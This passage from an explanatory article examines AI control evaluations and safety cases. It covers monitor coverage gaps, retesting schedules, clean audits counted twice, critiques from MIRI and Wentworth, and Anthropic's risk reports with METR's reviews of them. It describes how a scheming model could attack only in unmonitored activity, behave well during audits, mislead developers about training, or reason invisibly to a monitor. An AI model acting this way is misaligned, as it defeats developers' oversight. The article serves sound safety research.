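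Optimising against a simulator could make its small errors matter more. If a red team searches through thousands of attacks for the ones that score best in simulation, it will tend to find attacks that exploit the simulator's mistakes and would fail on a real system. A blue team that trains its monitor on simulated attacks could likewise end up with one that is good at catching only simulated attacks. Olmo and colleagues tested neither case over many rounds. They suggest checking the results against real attacks that neither team has used, which again requires an environment where someone can carry them out.

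### The conditions under which a result holds

Even a perfect test of a deployment applies only to the conditions at the time of the test, and developers often can't predict what work their models will receive. Redwood addresses this with an idea from reliability engineering, where designers state a "design basis", the range of conditions under which a system is safe to operate. The manufacturer of a lift, for example, has to show that it is safe at every load up to a stated maximum, and the building's owner has to keep the load within that limit.

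For an AI model, the blue team would state the range of deployment conditions along with the safeguards. It might specify which tools the model can use, how long its tasks can last, how many copies can run at once and how much work people have to review. The evaluators then test the worst conditions within the range instead of typical ones. If the deployment moves outside the range, the result no longer applies and the developer needs a new evaluation.

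Suppose a company has 100,000 honest runs a week and enough reviewers for an audit budget of 5%. If use of the model doubles and the company doesn't hire more reviewers, the budget falls to 2.5%, and a safety score measured at 5% is too high. A company that wants permission to grow to 200,000 runs a week with the same reviewers therefore has to test its safeguards at 2.5% from the start.

Testing a wide range of conditions gives a lower safety score, because the worst conditions in the range are worse. A narrow range gives a better score, but the developer must retest more often or turn down work that falls outside it. Conditions that a computer can count, such as runs per week or the number of copies of the model, are much easier to enforce than conditions about the kind of work, because it isn't obvious how to measure whether this month's programming tasks resemble last month's.

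### Retesting as models change

Models also become more capable during training, and a developer may want to use a model before its training is over. Redwood suggests running a full control evaluation at regular intervals, for example after every fourfold increase in effective training compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Doubling the computation and using algorithms that are twice as efficient counts as a fourfold increase.

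Each evaluation has to cover both the current model and the somewhat stronger versions that come before the next evaluation. A bare pass isn't enough for this, so evaluators could show that the model doesn't come close to getting past the safeguards, or that it fails even with advantages it wouldn't have in deployment. Developers could start with models they already trust, use those to check the safeguards for slightly stronger ones, and continue in small steps.

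Between full evaluations, the developer would run tests that take much less work, for example after every 25% increase in effective compute. Six such increases multiply effective compute by about 3.8, so there would be about six of these smaller tests for every full evaluation. They could use any tasks on which performance rises with the dangerous abilities, because they only need to show whether the model has improved faster than expected. If a model's scores went 40, 43, 46, 49 and then 62, the developer would pause and run a full control evaluation early, even though nobody knows what a score of 62 means for safety. The developer can't use the same tasks to improve its safeguards, because performance on them is only correlated with danger.

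The evaluation schedule is a safeguard that a model might attack. If a scheming model could mislead its developer about how much training had taken place, it could delay the next evaluation. Redwood therefore wants evaluators to consider this threat.

The plan also assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly, though frequent quick tests reduce its reliance on that assumption. Recent results from UK AISI suggest that particular abilities can increase sharply between models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed problems that would take at most 6 minutes. This ability matters to any developer whose monitor reads the model's written reasoning, and a quick test of ordinary programming might not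 reveal it. The figures compare separate models, however, so they don't show how suddenly the ability would appear within one training run.

Unchanged safeguards can also become less effective as models improve. In UK AISI's tests, excluding runs in which the model refused, earlier models got past a monitor of their actions unnoticed in less than 15% of attempts, compared with 45% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for the newest model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A two-year-old safety score for a monitor is therefore poor evidence about a new model, even if the company, tasks and monitor are the same.

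A retesting schedule based only on training compute would miss other reasons to retest. UK AISI has proposed testing again after significant changes to the system around a model, such as new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field or the ability to handle longer inputs. It also proposes retesting after outside developments, since other people's research may reveal how to get more out of an unchanged model.

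Evaluating on a fixed schedule would catch some of them. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI recommend that independent evaluators assess AI developers continuously from the inside and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. How this compares with Redwood's schedule depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grew tenfold in a year, it would take about seven months to grow fourfold and about five weeks to grow 25%. Quarterly reports would then come roughly twice as often as full control evaluations. If compute grew a hundredfold in a year, full evaluations would be due about every three and a half months, nearly as often as the reports.

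### How well a monitor works and how much it covers

A control evaluation measures how well a monitor does on the activity it sees. It doesn't measure how much of the company's activity that is. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) separate the two in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, Apollo Research's November list of six claims that evaluators should check about a developer's monitoring. The first three are about coverage, capability and trust:

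| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Monitors run in every context where the company uses models internally | A complete list of those contexts, checked against the logs |
| The monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, such as a model running inside the company outside its control | Control evaluations |
| The monitors are themselves trusted | Evidence that the monitoring model isn't scheming, or is too weak to |

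(The claims are Apollo's, and the right-hand column is one way to support them.)

A small gap in monitoring barely lowers the average safety score, but a model that knows about the gap can exploit it. Suppose the monitor detects 60% of attacks in the activity it covers, 10% succeed undetected, and 30% fail unnoticed. The safety score, which is the number of detected attacks divided by the number that are either detected or succeed, is then 86%. Suppose also that 25% of attacks succeed where there is no monitor. If the monitor covers 95% of the company's activity and the model attacks at random, the score is still 84%. If the model attacks only in the other 5%, the score is zero because no attack there can be detected. In a deployment of 200 million tasks, the model would have 10 million unmonitored tasks in which to attack.

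Gaps in a company's monitoring are easy to overlook because testers connect the monitor to the test environment before a control evaluation starts, so coverage in the test is always 100%. Finding out whether a team at the company has launched agents through an older tool that nobody connected to the monitor requires information about the company. Apollo Research uses this kind of coverage as an example when arguing that outside evaluators should see more than the finished model.

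The claim about trust is also hard to test in an ordinary control evaluation. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, developers often build monitors from their own internal models. These models may be capable enough to scheme. When the red team controls only the attacker, the test measures how well the monitor does if it is trying to catch attacks. If the monitor might let attacks through on purpose, the red team has to control the monitor as well.

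GovAI makes a similar distinction between coverage and performance in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. In offline monitoring, a monitor reads transcripts of what agents have already done, and people review whatever it flags. GovAI wants companies to report what share of their models' output they monitor in each type of deployment, separately from how often test attacks reach a human reviewer. A single combined figure could stay the same if a company improved its monitor but used it on a smaller share of output.

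Both figures concern detection, not prevention. monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out sandboxes, blocking and other ways of containing a model, and ask only whether someone would notice an attack on the monitoring and disclose it properly. A company could cover all its activity with an excellent, trusted monitor and still discover the theft of its model's weights only after it had happened.

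## Using the result in an argument that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer of an AI model names unacceptable outcomes, such as the theft of the model's weights, and then argues that they are unlikely in a particular deployment. A control evaluation can supply one of the premises of this argument.

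Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk from scheming into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(harm, given that it will)

The product of the first two factors is the chance that the model is scheming. A developer could argue that this is low because the model isn't capable of scheming, or because its training is unlikely to have made it a schemer. A developer could also argue that the last factor is low, either because the model is too weak to do serious harm even if nobody tried to stop it (harm inability) or because the safeguards would stop it (harm control). Control evaluations provide evidence for harm control. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues observed that developers were relying mainly on inability. They thought arguments from alignment could support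 a safety case but were not enough on their own, because there was little agreement on how to make them.

### What the control result leaves to other evidence

Suppose a control evaluation finds that the red team's best strategy has a 5% chance of causing harm before anyone catches the model, and the developer puts the chance of scheming at 20%. The overall risk is then 1%. The evaluation supplies only the 5%, and that figure is right only if several other things are true. The table shows what would happen to the overall risk if one premise failed and the others held. (All the figures are invented.)

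| Premise | Where the evidence comes from | Example of a failure | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team attacks at least as well as the model would | Elicitation and tests for sandbagging | The model would succeed three times as often | 3% |
| The evaluators have thought of every serious threat | Threat modelling | There is a 10% chance that the model knows an unguarded route | 2.9% |
| The test tasks resemble the real work | Deployment records and simulation | The model would succeed twice as often on real work | 2% |
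| The safeguards cover everything the model does | Logs and outside audits | The model knows of an unmonitored system where attacks always work | 20% |
| Nobody can steal the model and run it without safeguards | Security assessments | There is a 3% chance of theft, after which harm is certain | 1.6% |
| The chance of scheming is at most 20% | Training history and alignment tests | Nobody can defend any figure below 100% | 5% |

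The gap in coverage raises the risk most, but smaller failures also add to it. If the model attacks three times as well as the red team, may know an unguarded route and may be stolen, all with the probabilities in the table, the overall risk is about 5%.

To make the premise about threats easier to defend, Redwood suggests that the blue team name a safety property, such as "no large file leaves the data centre without approval", and show that it would be enough to prevent a whole class of disasters. Evaluators can then test whether that property holds instead of testing every plan for stealing the model. The red team still has to find threats that the properties don't cover. Computer security has often advanced this way. For example, programmers didn't worry about attackers learning secrets from how long a program takes to run until researchers showed that it was possible.

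The safeguards also have to stay as effective as they were in the test. Balesni and colleagues point out that human reviewers may become less vigilant after a long period without incidents, and that a model might learn how its safeguards work. They suggest regular simulated attacks during deployment, which would keep reviewers alert and show whether their detection rate had fallen.

### Successful and failed attacks

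A red team that gets past the safeguards has shown that they have a weakness, at least as tested, though someone still has to check that the attack didn't depend on a flaw in the test environment. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because either good safeguards or a poor red team could explain it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the safeguards have a serious weakness. If a strong red team would find it 90% of the time, a failure by that team lowers the chance to about 9%. If a weak red team would find it only 20% of the time, its failure lowers the chance to about 44%. An evaluator who thinks the red team is equally likely to be strong or weak should put the chance at about 31% after a failure. A genuine success by either team would show that the weakness exists.

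Balesni and colleagues include in their safety argument the premise that the red team is better at subverting the safeguards than the model is. They know of no reliable way to demonstrate this. They think it may be true for now, because a red team can learn from failed attacks, whereas a scheming model would probably be caught if its attacks failed. The red team may also have access to the company's security procedures, a search engine and help from trusted models. All of these advantages would matter less if the model were much more capable.

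In the proposed procedure, the red team suggests a way for the model to violate a safety property and a test of whether it could. The blue team can object that the proposal is unfair. A judge decides whether the violation would be serious enough to invalidate the safety case and whether the test is a good one. If the safeguards fail the test, the blue team has to change them, and a new round begins. The process ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts, so the ending alone doesn't show whether the safeguards work or the red team gave up early.

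The safety argument depends partly on whether the red team is motivated to find flaws. Finding a flaw can delay a release, which an employer may not welcome. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying red-teamers partly according to the seriousness of the flaws they find, not giving them shares in the company, and bringing in outsiders such as government institutes. They would let the blue team hold shares, so that it cares about the company's long-term interests, and reward it for needing only a few rounds to produce safeguards that withstand red-teaming.

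A successful attack doesn't always mean that current models are dangerous, because the red team may have advantages that the models lack. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher, working inside Anthropic in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that doing the same would be very hard for current models, because monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately.

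An evaluator who conservatively assumed that a schemer's planning is invisible would count this as a failure of the safeguards. METR's more reassuring conclusion holds only if current models can't plan such an attack without writing it down. That premise is harder to defend for newer models, because UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra can solve difficult maths problems without writing out any working.

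### Counting clean audits twice

A developer can easily use one observation to support two premises. Redwood warns about doing this with clean audits, which may seem to show both that the model probably isn't scheming and that the safeguards are working.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming. Before deployment, people check a month of the model's work, and the developer will withhold the model if they find an attack. The developer believes that this check would expose half of schemers, and that a schemer that got past it would have a 20% chance of causing harm. If the check is counted as one of the safeguards, the chance of harm given scheming is 10%, and the overall risk is 2%.

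The check finds nothing, and since half of all schemers would have failed it, the developer can lower its estimate of the chance of scheming from 20% to about 11%. But a schemer that has passed the check has a 20% chance of causing harm, so the overall risk is now about 2.2%. If the developer instead multiplies 11% by 10%, a schemer's chance of causing harm before the check result was known, it gets 1.1%. That is half the correct figure because it counts the check twice, once as evidence against scheming and again as a safeguard that might still catch a schemer.

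The problem is worse if the model can produce the clean result on purpose. A schemer that knows about the check could behave well for the month. If every schemer did this, the check would detect none of them, so the chance of scheming would still be 20% after a clean result. The overall risk would then be 4%, nearly four times the developer's estimate.

Redwood's remedy is to evaluate the whole plan as if the check had not happened yet. The evaluators treat the check as part of the safeguards, leave the chance of scheming at 20%, and let the red team decide how the model behaves both during the month and afterwards. The safeguards can respond to anything the check finds, but the evaluators don't also adjust their estimates.

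For instance, the developer may want to reduce human review after a clean month. Suppose a schemer would then cause harm 35% of the time instead of 20%. The red team would have the attack policy behave well until the developer reduced the review, and then attack. The estimated overall risk of this plan would therefore be 7%, compared with 4% for leaving the review unchanged. A developer who decided to reduce the review only after seeing the clean month would not have tested whether a schemer could exploit that decision.

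There are exceptions. Evaluators may use an observation that the model had no realistic way to influence, such as its performance in ordinary supervised training if sandbagging there is very unlikely. The developer should stop if the early checks find something plainly alarming.

The argument resembles "updateless" decision theories, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing the evidence. The developer could instead model how a schemer might influence its choice of safeguards, but the schemer might also influence the procedure for making that choice, and so on. Redwood was only about 80% confident that this part of its reasoning had no substantial errors.

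The arithmetic against counting the same evidence twice is hard to dispute. Whether evaluators should leave the chance of scheming unchanged is more debatable, because a clean month is evidence against clumsy schemers. A developer could consider clumsy and careful schemers separately. If each kind accounts for half of the original 20% chance of scheming, a clean month rules out the clumsy kind and leaves an 11% chance of a careful schemer, which again gives a risk of 2.2%. But the developer would need to know what share of schemers would be clumsy, and nobody has good evidence about that.

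### How low a risk developers could demonstrate

In 2024, Redwood thought that well-run control evaluations could probably show a considerable reduction in risk. Its example was a risk of about 10% that AI takes over before it makes human labour obsolete, if the models are scheming. During that period, the models might make a research laboratory 30 times as productive.

In 2025, Shlegeris forecast for Redwood Research that leading companies probably wouldn't demonstrate a risk below 1% a year if AI overtook people soon. That threshold isn't directly comparable with Redwood's 10%, which assumes scheming and covers the whole period. If the period lasted four years, 10% would be about 2.6% a year for a model that was certainly scheming, and about 0.5% a year for one with a 20% chance of scheming. To demonstrate a risk below 1% a year, a developer who achieved Redwood's 10% would therefore also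 have to show that the chance of scheming was no more than about 39%, which a control evaluation can't do.

Shlegeris's pessimism was mostly about politics. He had become less hopeful about strong regulation, and thought AI companies considered his conservative assumptions too burdensome. If companies or governments required proof that the risk of takeover was below 1%, he thought it would be pretty reasonable to make developers use all of those assumptions. His forecast is also about evidence rather than the risk itself, since the risk from a company's AI might be below 1% even if the company can't show it.

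### Assumptions that nobody can yet justify

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticise AI evaluations in general, but their main objections also apply to control evaluations. They argue that tests of existing models assume that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks, and that evaluators have brought out the model's abilities.

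They think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is misuse by people, because experts can study what malicious people know and do. Justifying them is much harder when the danger is a model acting on its own. A model might notice a threat that people would miss, or cause harm in a way that no human would and that doesn't require the skill being tested. A firewall task, for example, is a good test only if any model that could do the real damage could also disable the firewall.

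Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They say development should stop if the justifications are inadequate. They would still run the evaluations, but wouldn't accept them as an argument that a model is safe.

Control researchers have replied to parts of this. Greenblatt's standard of self-elicitation is less demanding than Barnett and Thiergart's, which is that evaluators should approach the "true limit" of a model's ability. He also doesn't think the red team has to find every attack.

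Another seven of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions concern forecasts about future models, such as the assumption that warning signs will appear long enough before dangerous abilities do. A control evaluation avoids most of these because it tests the model the developer plans to use. They still apply to some extent between evaluations, when the developer relies on the model not improving too suddenly.

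These replies reduce what a developer has to justify, but they don't justify what is left. Balesni and colleagues, who want developers to write safety cases, say that nobody has confidently satisfied many of the assumptions. Redwood says it has no airtight standard that is easy to apply, but it expects control evaluations to be valuable even if developers handle some of the difficulties poorly.

They still disagree about what to do in the meantime: Barnett and Thiergart would stop development, while Shlegeris thinks control is more achievable than stopping. An imperfect evaluation is clearly better than none if the developer would go ahead anyway, but its result doesn't prove that the system is safe.

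### Whether scheming is the main danger

Another criticism is that control addresses the wrong source of risk. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) considers a simplified future in which developers first build early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people, and later build superintelligence. They hope to use the early AI to work out how to align the superintelligence.

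Wentworth thinks the typical disaster involves no scheming. The early AI produces alignment research that looks fine but is wrong, which he calls "slop". The developer's researchers don't notice, partly because they can't safely build a superintelligence to test the idea, and the company goes ahead. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but thinks most of the danger comes from later, stronger AI.

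This objection concerns the scope of a safety case. A perfect control result would show that the early model couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan of its own, but not that its alignment research was correct. If a developer relied on this research to build a stronger model, that model would need a separate safety case, with evidence that the research was sound.

In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks it is robustly good to prevent early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research. He says control also includes getting useful research out of a scheming model, though Redwood had mostly studied preventing sudden catastrophes because that was technically simpler. Getting good research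 from a model that isn't scheming is a separate problem, and he doesn't claim that control is a complete plan.

Some commenters worried that better control would speed up work on superintelligence as much as work on safety. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives AI developers more options. About eight months after the original exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their central disagreement but never debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

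Another commenter assigned a 10% risk of catastrophe to Wentworth's first stage, early AI, and a 99% risk to his second, superintelligence. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter assumed that each billion dollars spent on either problem would multiply the odds of surviving that stage by about 2.7, and concluded that both were very good uses of money.

On these numbers, however, the first billion would help much more if spent on alignment. It would raise the chance of surviving both stages to 2.4%, compared with 0.96% if spent on control. Spending on control would help more if the later problem were easier. With a 50% chance of surviving superintelligence, it would add about 3 percentage points instead of 0.06. The result depends heavily on the assumption that money is equally effective at both stages, which is close to what Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree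 about.

### Company risk reports and METR's reviews

Companies have begun to publish arguments that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, this was the first time a model developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

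METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of rogue deployments by AI agents used internally at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all took part in this outside assessment. The report's question is broader than whether a monitor catches attacks in a control setting.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the more detailed public example. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on its 186 pages, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The argument has eight main claims, of which these five show most clearly how it divides the work between capability, alignment and safeguards:

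| Claim | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| The models have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" |
| The models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and that nobody has discovered | "very unlikely" |
| Severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and that nobody has discovered, will do harm | expected harm is "low" |
| Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | "likely" |
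| Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from undiscovered pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely" |

The last claim is the closest to what a control evaluation measures, and Anthropic words it more cautiously than its other claims about safeguards. If "somewhat likely" meant 60%, there would be a 40% chance that the safeguards failed, so they would not be enough on their own to keep the overall risk below 1%. The chance of undiscovered pervasive misalignment would also have to be below 2.5%, unless the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

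Anthropic gives four arguments that this kind of misalignment is very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It says each argument alone makes the misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so its combined claim is stronger than any of the four. This is reasonable if the arguments are mostly independent. If a careful schemer could defeat several of them in the same way, for example by passing the alignment tests for every model generation, combining them would come close to counting the same evidence twice.

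The report also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Much of the monitoring it describes is offline, which can be enough if the company can still undo the damage. For irreversible harm, the argument has to rely more on measures that can prevent an action, such as sandboxes, security for the model's weights and reviews of code changes.

In one section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment. As with a red team's attacks, finding a flaw is more informative than failing to find one. People can check any mistake Claude finds and correct the report, but Claude's approval is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because a scheming model would also have reason to approve it.

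METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes then assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

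Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

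So METR and Anthropic agree on the rating but not on what supports it. In the terms of Balesni et al. (2024), METR accepts an argument from harm inability much more readily than one from harm control. This difference matters for the next model because a developer can keep its safeguards and training methods but can't expect a more capable model to have the same limits.

METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would have produced a rating of "low" either way, the rating is weak evidence, like a failed attack by a poor red team. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibilities that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale. Either would undermine the premise METR found most convincing.
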